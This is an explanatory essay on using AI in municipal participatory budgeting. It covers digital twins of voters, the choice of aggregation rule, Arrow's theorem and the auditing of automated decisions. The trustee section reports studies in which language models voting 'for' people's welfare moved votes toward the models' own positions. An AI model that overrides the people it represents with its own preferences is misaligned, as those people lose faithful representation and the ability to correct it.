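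This argument is persuasive for the assistant but less so for the budget, because a good clerk's standards don't determine whether to fund the pool or the roads. Residents could negotiate principles for that choice too, but they would still be arguing about whose need comes first. So far the critique has had little effect on how developers train models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for still treating preferences, and the values behind them, as fixed and the same for everyone.

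### Digital twins

Another approach is to predict people's choices directly, without a theory of what they want. A digital twin is a model built to predict how a particular citizen would choose. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports the best-known test of digital twins as stand-ins for voters.

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers visited a website that showed them pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they would put first. The researchers used 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people and covering 67 proposals. They trained six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each training example described a participant's age, sex, education, location and political views, followed by one of their choices. The models then predicted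 the other half's choices from descriptions of those participants.

The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7 per cent of the time. The next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was right 70.4 per cent of the time, and guessing would have given 50. Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted between 65 and 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction. These results matter for unbundling because a twin that could only guess its owner's party would add little to an ordinary election.

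But in this test the models had seen none of the individual's own choices. They predicted what a person of that age, education and outlook would choose, so two people with the same description would get the same prediction. All six were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education, even after the researchers had balanced the training data. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some predictions, and in some cases a model gave consistent answers less than 70 per cent of the time.

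The models were more useful for estimating the opinion of the whole group. The researchers took a random 5 per cent of the participants, about 13 people, and measured how well their choices reproduced the popularity of each proposal among all 267. The sample explained about 30 per cent of the variation by itself, and about 75 per cent when a model added predictions for some of the other participants. The gain was smaller with larger samples. Because the participants were volunteers, the study provides little evidence about Brazil as a whole. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that the models aren't ready for full use in such a system.

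These models date from 2023 and 2024. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reprints the results for the same models, then builds twins of Swiss political parties from their members' parliamentary records. The best evidence on newer models and much richer personal data comes from another group.

### Five hundred answers per person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

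They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.83. This measure is lenient, and its values aren't comparable with the Brazilian percentages.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
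|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographic facts alone. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well a twin predicts who will give higher answers than others, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and it was even lower on political questions. Accuracy was lower for poorer and less educated people and for people with strong political views.

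The researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 still had the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.23. Models released since then may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal to solve the problem.

Earlier studies had reported much higher figures. In one, twins built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people predicted their answers to a standard American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced those answers later. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders can't examine those data, and that the interviews may have overlapped with the survey questions. If someone discussed her religion in the interview, her twin could easily predict how often she prays. The town needs predictions about new things, such as a bus to another town's pool, which is closer to what Peng and colleagues tested.

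The twins also erred in consistent directions. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a population of twins would look more united than the real one. Twins were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and more accurate on factual questions, often answering them perfectly when the people they modelled didn't. A town that asked its residents' twins whether software should help set the budget might well get a more favourable answer than the residents would give.

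On a typical question, the average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would be about as inaccurate, and a council could do that by phone in an afternoon.

Even so, people may be content with an AI representative. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways: speaking directly in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them first, and giving their views to a single AI that decided by itself. Average satisfaction, out of 10, was 7.6 for speaking directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately.

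The study didn't test that belief by comparing the agent's predictions with choices the person made independently. It did find another source of unfairness. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to the wishes of the people they represented. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less. If residents brought their own agents to a budget discussion, their influence would depend partly on which model their agent used and how assertive they had told it to be.

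### Delegates and trustees

Twins with more information than their owners raise the old question of whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as the people he represents would vote, or a trustee, who votes for what he judges to be good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

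Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in each role. They had GPT-4o invent 100 varied American voters, then had four models vote on their behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no, either in the short and long term or in each of six five-year periods. A formula combined the scores, and the higher total decided the vote.

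Whoever sets the discount rate can change Marta's vote without changing any of the scores. Suppose a trustee scores the pool at 70 for Marta in the first period and 30 in each of the next five, because her knees will get worse, and scores the roads at 40 throughout. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the pool wins by about 99 to 79. If each counts nine-tenths as much, the roads win by about 187 to 181.

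In the study, trustees that put heavy weight on the long term mostly moved towards expert opinion where experts largely agree. With GPT-4o mini, support for allowing genetically modified food rose from 53 per cent among the voters to 100 per cent. But votes also moved on questions where experts have no agreed answer. Support for more immigration rose from 66 to 98 per cent with GPT-4o, and support for universal healthcare reached at least 96 per cent with all four models. The votes generally moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. Fulay and colleagues found this pattern especially strong for Republican and lower-income voters.

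| Share voting yes | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tariffs, delegate | 63% | 57% | 60% | 64% |
| Higher tariffs, trustee | 99% | 91% | 56% | 3% |
| Race and gender in hiring and admissions, delegate | 70% | 57% | 63% | 56% |
| Race and gender in hiring and admissions, trustee | 60% | 26% | 89% | 95% |

Tariffs fit the study's conclusion poorly. Fulay and colleagues count free trade among the questions on which experts agree, yet two of the four models acting as trustees moved sharply towards tariffs. All four models acted for the same 100 voters and largely agreed on how those people would vote, but they disagreed widely on what was good for them. A town that appointed an AI trustee would therefore decide much of the result when it chose the supplier.

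No real voters took part, so the study can't show whether people would accept a trustee's vote after hearing the reasons for it. This gap matters because a trustee is supposed to find something like a person's considered preference. A model might correctly work out that Marta would put the roads first if she knew about her clinic's bus, but it could also tell her about the bus and let her vote. She would then benefit from its knowledge without relying on its estimate of her welfare, and she could correct it if the bus company had changed its plans.

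### When small errors change the result

Even a delegate with no views of its own can produce the wrong budget. Suppose a twin predicts each choice correctly 77 per cent of the time, as in the best Brazilian result, and makes five choices for its owner. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.77⁵, or about 27 per cent, so most residents' ballots would include at least one vote they wouldn't have cast. To get a whole ballot right 77 per cent of the time, the twin would need to be right about 95 per cent of the time on each choice. If errors tended to occur on the same ballots, more ballots would be entirely right, but the others would contain more mistakes on average.

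Defenders of twins can answer that mistakes about individuals matter less if they cancel out in the total, and sometimes they do. Suppose 520 of the town's 1,000 residents favour a project and 480 oppose it, and that twins get 23 per cent of each group wrong. They correctly count 400 supporters and wrongly add 110 opponents, which makes 510, or 51 per cent. The margin has shrunk, but the project still wins. Errors that are equally common on both sides pull the result towards an even split, but on average they don't reverse the majority as long as the twins do better than guessing.

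Now suppose the twins get 30 per cent of supporters wrong and 15 per cent of opponents. The average error is still about 23 per cent, so a test of overall accuracy would show no difference.

| | Supporters the twins count correctly | Opponents the twins count as supporters | Support the twins report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% errors on both sides | 400 of 520 | 110 of 480 | 51% |
| 30% among supporters, 15% among opponents | 364 of 520 | 72 of 480 | 44% |

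In the second case, the twins turn a 52 per cent majority into a 44 per cent minority. Such uneven errors are likely wherever support for a project varies with education, income or ideology, because both the Brazilian and the American twins were less accurate for some educational, income or ideological groups. The youth centre could easily be affected, since it is in the poorest district.

A town that knew both error rates could correct for them. It would subtract 15 percentage points, the rate at which the twins wrongly count opponents as supporters, from the reported 43.6 per cent. It would then divide the remaining 28.6 by 0.55, which is 1 minus the two error rates, to get the true 52 per cent. But a small mistake in the error rates can change the result. If the town thought the twins missed 25 per cent of supporters instead of 30, it would divide by 0.60 and get just under 48 per cent,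 and the project would lose again.

To measure both rates to within five percentage points, the town would have to ask about 340 of its 1,000 residents how they would vote, and even that might not be precise enough, so it might as well ask everyone. Twins make more sense where a full vote is impractical, such as when screening several hundred proposals for the few that deserve one, provided that people can also put forward proposals the twins have rejected.

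The town could instead send each resident the ballot her twin has filled in and let her correct it before it counts. This would save time for residents who read the draft. But with five choices at 77 per cent accuracy, about 730 of the 1,000 drafts would contain at least one mistake. If half of the residents approved theirs unread, about 365 people would cast at least one vote they didn't agree with.

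## Turning many wishes into one budget

Suppose the town's digital twins made no mistakes and the council knew exactly which projects each of its 1,000 residents wanted. The council can't afford all five projects, so it would still need an aggregation rule to turn those wishes into one budget. Three sensible rules produce three different budgets from the same ballots.

Of the 1,000 ballots, 550 are for the pool and the roads, 50 for the pool alone, 250 for the youth centre and the library, and 150 for the ramps and the library.

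### The same ballots under three rules

Most cities that hold such votes fund the most-approved projects first and continue down the list until the money runs out. In the town, the pool (€300,000) and the roads (€200,000) use up the budget, and the 400 residents who approved neither project get nothing.

A council that wanted value for money could instead divide each project's approvals by its cost. The ramps have 5 approvals per €1,000, the library 4, the roads 2.75, the pool 2 and the youth centre 1.67. The council funds the ramps, the library and the roads, which leaves €170,000. The pool, which has the most approvals overall, is next but costs more than that, so the council skips it and funds the youth centre, for a total of €480,000. Now 950 residents get something, but Marta and the other 49 who approved only the pool get nothing.

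These two rules are closer relatives than they look. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, treat them as one procedure, which picks the project *p* with the highest value of

Σ *u*ᵢ(*p*) / cost(*p*)

where *u*ᵢ(*p*) is the satisfaction that resident *i* gets from the project. If every approved project gives one unit of satisfaction, this is approvals per euro. If satisfaction is proportional to cost, the cost cancels out and only the number of approvals matters. A council that simply counts approvals therefore acts as if the pool gave each swimmer ten times the satisfaction that the ramps give each of their supporters, because it costs ten times as much.

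Neither assumption is very plausible. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, describe a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris. A sports facility that needed €560,000 of work got 775 votes, and a school project to build a board game, which needed €3,000, got 670. Taken at face value, these votes would make the board game far better value for money. Peters and colleagues think it more likely that the ballot gave voters no way to show how much they valued each project.

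The same paper proposes the rule now called the method of equal shares. It gives each resident an equal part of the budget in imaginary money, €500 in the town, which can pay only for projects she approves. The council then repeats three steps:

1. Set aside any project whose supporters can't cover its cost with the money they have left.
2. For each remaining project, spread the cost over its supporters as evenly as possible. Anyone who can't afford her part pays what she has, and the others make up the difference.
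3. Divide the largest payment by the satisfaction the project gives. Fund the project with the lowest result, and take the payments from its supporters.

When satisfaction is measured by cost and all supporters pay equally, the number in step 3 is (cost ÷ supporters) ÷ cost, or 1 ÷ supporters. At the start it is 1/600 for the pool, 1/550 for the roads, 1/400 for the library and 1/150 for the ramps. The youth centre's 250 supporters cannot afford it, because it costs €150,000 and they have only €125,000 between them.

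| Round | Project funded | Supporters | Each pays | Each has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool | 600 | €500 | €0 |
| 2 | Library | 400 | €250 | €250 |
| 3 | Ramps | 150 | €200 | €50 |

After the first round, the road supporters have no money left, because all of them also approved the pool. After the third round, the youth centre's supporters have €62,500, still not enough to fund it. The council stops at €430,000, and every resident gets at least one project that he or she approved.

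| | Most approvals first | Approvals per euro | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Pool, roads | Ramps, library, roads, youth centre | Pool, library, ramps |
| Total cost | €500,000 | €480,000 | €430,000 |
| Residents with nothing they approved | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Approved projects per resident | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Average cost of the projects a resident approved and got | €290,000 | €192,000 | €224,500 |

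Counting approvals does best on the last row, approvals per euro on the row above it, and equal shares on the number of residents left out. The council can't find out which row matters most by learning more about what residents want from the list.

### What an equal share guarantees

Peters and colleagues proved that equal shares satisfies a condition called extended justified representation. In its simplest form, for approval ballots, the condition applies to any group of voters who all approve the same set of projects and whose proportional share of the budget would pay for that set. At least one member of the group must approve at least as many of the funded projects as the set contains.

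The library's 400 supporters are 40 per cent of the town, so their share of the budget is €200,000, twice what the library costs. Funding only the pool and roads gives none of them anything, which violates the condition. The 50 residents who approved only the pool have a share of €25,000, too little for any project on the list. The condition therefore doesn't entitle them to anything on their own, and they got the pool because 550 others also wanted it.

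Peters and colleagues also proved that a rule can't be proportional if it uses only people's preferences and the list of affordable packages, even when both are completely known. The rule also needs the cost of each project. Their example has two towns with $90,000 each. In both, 60,000 Leftside residents want three local projects and 30,000 Rightside residents want one, and the budget can cover either all three Leftside projects or two of them plus Rightside's. Leftside's proportional share is $60,000 and Rightside's is $30,000. In the first town, Leftside's projects cost $20,000 each, so its share pays for all three, while Rightside's project costs more than Rightside's share. In the second, every project costs $30,000, so Leftside's share pays for two and Rightside's pays for one. A rule that ignored costs would have to choose the same package in both towns, so its choice wouldn't be proportional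 in one of them.

Faliszewski and colleagues recounted real ballots from seven Polish cities to see how much the choice of rule would matter. If Warsaw had put all its projects into one citywide vote, 16 per cent of voters would have got none of the projects they approved under the usual rule, compared with 6 per cent under equal shares. The average cost of the projects a voter approved and got would have been 13 per cent lower under equal shares. In the Warsaw district of Bielany in 2020, education projects attracted a third of the votes. They would have received 5 per cent of the money under the usual rule and 26 per cent under equal shares.

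In a supervised student project, *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recounted the ballots from 35 Amsterdam votes and found that equal shares would have moved about a fifth of the money. Satisfaction would have been more equal among voters but slightly lower in total. Unlike in Bielany, the match between spending and the types of project people voted for did not change significantly overall.

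These recounts use ballots that people filled in under the old rule, and they might have voted differently under a new one. Cities have begun to find out, now that equal shares is used in practice (*Komitee Equal Shares*, 2025).

### Details that change the winner

A council that adopts equal shares must still decide, among other things, how to measure satisfaction. If each approved project counts as one unit whatever its cost, the project with the smallest payment per supporter comes first. The ramps cost each supporter €200, the library €250 and the roads about €364, and after those three the pool's supporters can't afford the pool. If the council then spends the remaining €170,000 on the best-value project that fits, it funds the youth centre. The result is the same budget as ranking by approvals per euro, and Marta again gets nothing.

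The basic method often leaves money unspent because supporters have some imaginary money left but not enough for any project. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in real elections it allocates only 45 per cent of the budget on average, so organisers add a completion step to spend the rest. In the town this step changes nothing, because both unfunded projects cost more than the remaining €70,000. But a €60,000 youth project would have won funding, because its supporters had €62,500. The people who draw up proposals therefore influence the result by how much they ask for.

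The completion step becomes important if one of the 50 swimmers leaves her ballot blank. The pool's other 599 supporters then have €299,500, which is €500 too little, so the council funds the roads, the library and the ramps and has €170,000 left.

If the completion step funds the most popular project that still fits, the youth centre gets the money and the pool stays shut. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend instead raising everyone's imaginary money by one unit and running the method again. This repeats until nothing more fits or the next increase would overspend the real budget. At €501 each, the 599 swimmers have €300,099 between them, so the method funds the pool, then the library and the ramps, and stops. Few councillors would expect the choice of how to use up spare money to decide whether the pool reopens.

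### What Arrow's theorem adds

Approval ballots contain little information, so one might hope that fuller ballots would remove the disagreement between rules. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that they can't remove all of it. Suppose there are at least three possible budgets and that each resident ranks them all. A rule has to turn these rankings into one ranking for the town, and it should meet four conditions:

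- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the residents' rankings are.
- If everyone ranks one budget above another, the town does too.
- The town's order of any two budgets depends only on how residents order those two, and not on where they place a third.
- No single resident's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all four. Majority voting fails the first. Suppose three councillors rank the three budgets in the town's table as follows.

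| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Most approvals | Approvals per euro | Equal shares |
| Councillor 2 | Approvals per euro | Equal shares | Most approvals |
| Councillor 3 | Equal shares | Most approvals | Approvals per euro |

The most-approvals budget beats the approvals-per-euro budget, the approvals-per-euro budget beats equal shares, and equal shares beats the most-approvals budget, each by two votes to one. Each budget loses to another, so if the councillors vote on two at a time, whoever decides the order can decide the winner.

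Arrow's theorem assumes complete and honest rankings, so better inference doesn't get around it. Even a system that read every resident's mind would have to break one of the four conditions. But some rules break a condition only rarely, or break one that matters little in a given town. The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that collective decisions are meaningless, though people sometimes read it that way.

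It also covers only rules that use people's order of preference, so a council could avoid it by using how strongly people want things. An AI could help by asking each resident about trade-offs, but the answers are hard to compare. If Marta rates the pool at 8 out of 10 and her neighbour rates the ramps at 8, the council must decide whether the two eights mean the same thing before it can add them up. Even a common scale would not settle which budget to choose, as the example of Ana, Bruno and Carla showed.

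### A rule trained to win votes

If no rule is best by every standard, people could choose one themselves, and an AI could search for a rule they would choose. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this at DeepMind with a four-player investment game.

In each of ten rounds, one player (the "head") receives 10 coins and the other three (the "tails") receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. The researchers compared their AI's rule with three traditional ones. A *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. A *libertarian* rule returns each player's own contribution plus 60 per cent. A *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their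 coins that each player contributed, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose the head contributes 5 of her 10 coins and each tail contributes all 4 of his. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Paid to the head | Paid to each tail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

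Each traditional rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in the fund, and contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to hold coins back but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9. In the experiment, heads didn't learn to contribute more under this rule, which left less for everyone.

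To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to train an AI to design rules that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New human players played one game under the AI's rule and one under a rival rule, then voted for the rule they would rather play under again for money. The researchers added the new data to the virtual players' training and repeated the process.

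The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4 per cent, not reliably different from a tie. It also won 63.3 per cent against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

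Koster and colleagues tried a second designer that learned from simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, it paid mostly the tails, who have three of the four votes. Heads then stopped contributing, and everyone became poorer. Overall, 57.2 per cent of players preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

That failure shows that the head was protected because the other players needed her coins. They outnumbered her three to one, but a rule that took too much from her lost votes. The town's other residents don't depend on its wheelchair users in this way. An AI looking for the budget most residents would vote for would choose the pool and the roads. 550 residents would prefer that budget to the equal-shares budget because they would get both of their projects instead of one. Another 400 would prefer equal shares, and the remaining 50 would get the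 pool either way.

Koster and colleagues call this danger the "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority, and they suggest adding protection for minorities to the AI's goal. Somebody would then have to decide how much protection to add, and a majority vote is a poor way to decide that. Koster and colleagues also deny that their results support government by AI, and present the method as a way to develop policies that elected people would still have to adopt.

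The players also had the advantage of living under both rules, though only for ten rounds, before choosing between them. The town's residents vote on a pool and a youth centre without first having had each for a year.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by several of the same researchers, describes similar work on auctions and taxes. In one project, simulated people gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while an AI planner set their tax rates. The planner learned to maximize total income multiplied by equality. Multiplying the two is reasonable, but it fixes how much income the planner will give up for a little more equality, and the researchers chose this formula before training began.

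The review argues for such methods mainly because they can search far more rules than a person could think of, including rules for problems that mathematical analysis has not solved. It also warns that powerful networks are often harder to interpret. The rule in the investment game was an exception because its designer had no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers could therefore draw the whole rule as a surface showing what each player would receive for any combination of contributions.

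Language models can also write rules for participatory budgeting. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, tested such rules on more than 600 real budgets from four countries. The rules generally gave voters more total satisfaction than those written by experts and were similarly fair. Earlier researchers had proved that total satisfaction and fairness conflict, so even a better rule has to compromise between them.

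### Asking a language model for the budget

A council could also skip the rule and ask a language model which projects to fund. Damle and Faltings (2025) tested this in *LLMs for Resource Allocation* with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 70B, NVIDIA's version of it, and Qwen2.5 72B. The 24 test cases came from an online experiment, and each had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters, and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

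The models always received the projects and their costs. Sometimes they also received the votes, in some cases written as ordinary sentences. At other times they received only the voters' age, sex and education instead of the votes, and had to infer what these people wanted. Damle and Faltings compared the total satisfaction from the models' allocations with the total from the approvals-per-euro rule. An allocation was valid if it had the right format and stayed within the budget.

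| What the model knew about voters | Satisfaction, compared with the benchmark | Valid allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Their votes | 67% | 80% |
| Age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |
| Their votes, as sentences | 70% | 75% |

Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the budgets were unusable. In one case, Llama picked five projects costing about $816,000 when it had $500,000. Its written reasoning included a note that the list was over budget and a shorter list of three projects, but its final answer still contained all five. In another case, it stopped after spending $137,000 of $500,000.

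The models did about as well without the votes as with them. Damle and Faltings take this as a promising sign that language models can infer what people want, but the detailed results suggest that a large part of the explanation is that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them. One set of instructions told the models to follow the approvals-per-euro rule step by step. A short program that did so would score 100 per cent by definition, but the models scored between 55 and 59 per cent even when given the votes.

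Qwen did benefit from the votes under the other two sets of instructions. It scored 90 per cent with the votes and 82 per cent without them when told to treat the task as an optimisation problem, and 88 per cent with them and 69 per cent without when told to build up a budget from several smaller ones. Both Llama models scored lower with the votes than without, averaged over all three sets of instructions. The overall averages with and without the votes are similar partly because Qwen's gains and the Llamas' losses cancel out.

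A good score without votes doesn't require much insight into voters either, because the benchmark favours cheap projects and the models were given the prices. If the town ignored every ballot and bought the cheapest projects first, it would fund the ramps, the library, the youth centre and the roads, the same projects as in the approvals-per-euro budget. In this example, a system that knew nothing about the residents would score 100 per cent. To judge whether 68 per cent reflects inference, it would help to know how a rule based only on prices would have scored on the same 24 cases.

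Damle and Faltings also checked the inference more directly, by comparing the projects that the models predicted would be popular with those that were. For the most popular three-quarters of projects, the lists overlapped by 49 to 73 per cent, which is no better than the 75 per cent or so expected from two random lists of that size. For the most popular quarter, the overlap was 31 to 47 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. The models probably inferred something about the favourites, though not enough to replace a vote.

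GPT-4o wrote the sentences for this test by translating the numerical votes, so none of them left out a project, hinted at a wish or asked for something that wasn't on the list. The 70 per cent result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle letters from real residents.

Newer models probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and any competent system could run the benchmark rule as a program instead of imitating it in prose. The council would then reliably get the approvals-per-euro budget, and Marta could reasonably ask why the council chose that rule.

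### Who counts, and who can tilt the count

The choice of rule is only one of the decisions that determine what "the town" wants. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists three: whose wishes count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. The teenagers who would use the youth centre may be too young to vote, and swimmers from the next village may not be eligible. A ballot that asks for points instead of approvals would measure strength of feeling but would also reward exaggeration.

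Each of these questions has several defensible answers. Baum regards this as an opportunity for abuse, because a designer can work out which answer produces the result she already wants and then defend it on principle. For example, a treasurer who favours the roads could defend the most-approvals rule by saying, correctly, that it is simple and familiar.

People who didn't design the system can also influence the result by changing who takes part, what participants believe or what the system records. Baum calls all of this manipulation, but deliberately uses the word broadly to include moral education and honest persuasion. A campaigner who explains to the swimmers what kerbs are like for wheelchair users changes the town's combined wishes, and it would be absurd to stop her. The town needs a standard that distinguishes her from someone spreading false cost figures.

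Voters can misreport their own wishes too. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes reward a dishonest ballot, unless one person decides everything. Under equal shares, for example, a resident who is confident that others will pay for the pool may leave it off her ballot and save her €500 for something else. If several swimmers do this, they lose the pool. Ordinary voters seldom know enough about other people's ballots to do this well, but an AI assistant that filled in thousands of ballots might.

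Some procedures do make honesty the best strategy. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers less than the item is worth to her can lose it, but she can't reduce what she pays if she wins. Offering more helps her win only when the price is above what the item is worth to her. But the method depends on payments in real money, and a council that charged residents to influence its budget would favour those who could afford it.

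Koster and colleagues encouraged honest voting in another way, by choosing between rules in a lottery weighted by votes. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance of governing the final rounds. In such a lottery between two options, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. The town could choose between two budgets in the same way, but residents might not accept a pool staying shut because of an unlucky draw.

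The residents could vote on the rule itself, but the council would need a rule for counting that vote, and it would already have decided who could take part. Baum concludes that society's combined values cannot settle these choices, because the choices determine what the combined values are. Somebody has to make them on other grounds and give reasons. The council can at least do so before the vote, by publishing the rule, the measure of satisfaction and the completion step while nobody knows which projects they will favour. If it waits until it has the ballots, the councillors will know that one rule would lead to reopening Marta's pool and another to building the youth centre.

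## Checking the allocation and keeping the power to reverse it

A council that publishes its rule in advance can still apply the rule to mistaken records. If the pool stays shut, Marta can read the rule and still not know whether the system correctly inferred what she wanted. The town needs to check the system's work while it can still reverse the allocation. It needs more than one kind of check, because each misses some kinds of failure.

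### Before anyone is affected

The easiest check is to tell each resident what the system has inferred about her and ask whether it is right. For example, the assistant might tell Marta it has recorded that she wants the pool repaired so that she can swim, and she might reply that she mainly wants exercise and company. The town should store her correction beside the original inference, because a year of corrections would show what the system tends to get wrong.

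This catches misreadings, such as logging a question about the cost of closing the pool as a wish to close it. It misses mistakes when people don't reply or approve a summary without reading it. Zheng and colleagues found that people check less after an assistant has questioned them, so many residents could be approving summaries unread. To estimate how many mistakes are missed, the town could recruit 100 volunteers, tell them their summaries may contain a deliberate mistake, and put one in every summary. If 60 volunteers notice, the check catches about 60% of mistakes. If 90 residents across the town then correct their real summaries, about 150 records were probably mistaken, and 60 are still wrong. The true number may be higher, because the volunteers knew there might be a mistake.

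Restating a wish also can't catch a mistake that the resident shares. If Marta doesn't know that her clinic's bus depends on the roads, she will confirm that she wants the pool.

The next check is to run the system beside the human process without letting it affect any decisions. For a year, the council sets its budget and decides housing applications as usual. The system does the same work, and nobody on the council sees its answers until the council has made its own decisions. Overspent budgets and missing data show up quickly this way, without harming residents.

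Disagreements are harder to interpret. Suppose the council and the system decide the same 100 housing applications and differ on ten. An officer reviews those ten files without knowing which answer came from which, and sides with the council six times and with the system four. This review doesn't show whether the other 90 decisions were right, because the council and the system may have made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a real danger if the system learned from the council's past decisions. A trial in which the system's answers have no effect also can't show how people will behave once those answers count. Residents have no reason yet to exaggerate their needs to the system, and officials have had no chance to grow used to following it.

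### Errors by group

A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1,000 people entitled to home care apply, and the system wrongly refuses 40 of them, or 4 per cent. It refuses 27 of the 900 who applied in the national language, or 3 per cent, and 13 of the 100 who applied in another language, or 13 per cent. Only a comparison by group would show that people in the smaller group were more than four times as likely to be wrongly refused.

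The comparison works only for groups that the town has recorded. If no file says who uses a wheelchair, nobody can calculate an error rate for wheelchair users, and the comparison leaves out people who never apply. Even with good records, error rates for small groups are uncertain. If the system made no mistakes about ten wheelchair users, its true error rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the same method that auditors use for larger samples.

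The council also has to decide which errors to compare. Statisticians have shown that when the share of eligible people differs between two groups, an imperfect score generally can't be equally reliable for both and also produce the same rates of wrongful refusal and wrongful approval in each. A claim that the system is "fair between groups" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure used.

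### What 200 clean files show

Suppose a regional benefits agency lets software make 40,000 decisions a year. An auditor draws 200 at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

If 0.1 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the auditor would find no errors in the sample 82 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent were wrong, the auditor would still find none 13 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 5 per cent only when the error rate reaches about 1.5 per cent. So after finding no errors, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1.5 per cent, but can't say that it is zero. A rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 600 wrong decisions among the 40,000.

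A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of files.

| Files checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong decisions in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

If the auditor finds a single error in 200 files, the limit rises to about 2.35 per cent, or 940 decisions.

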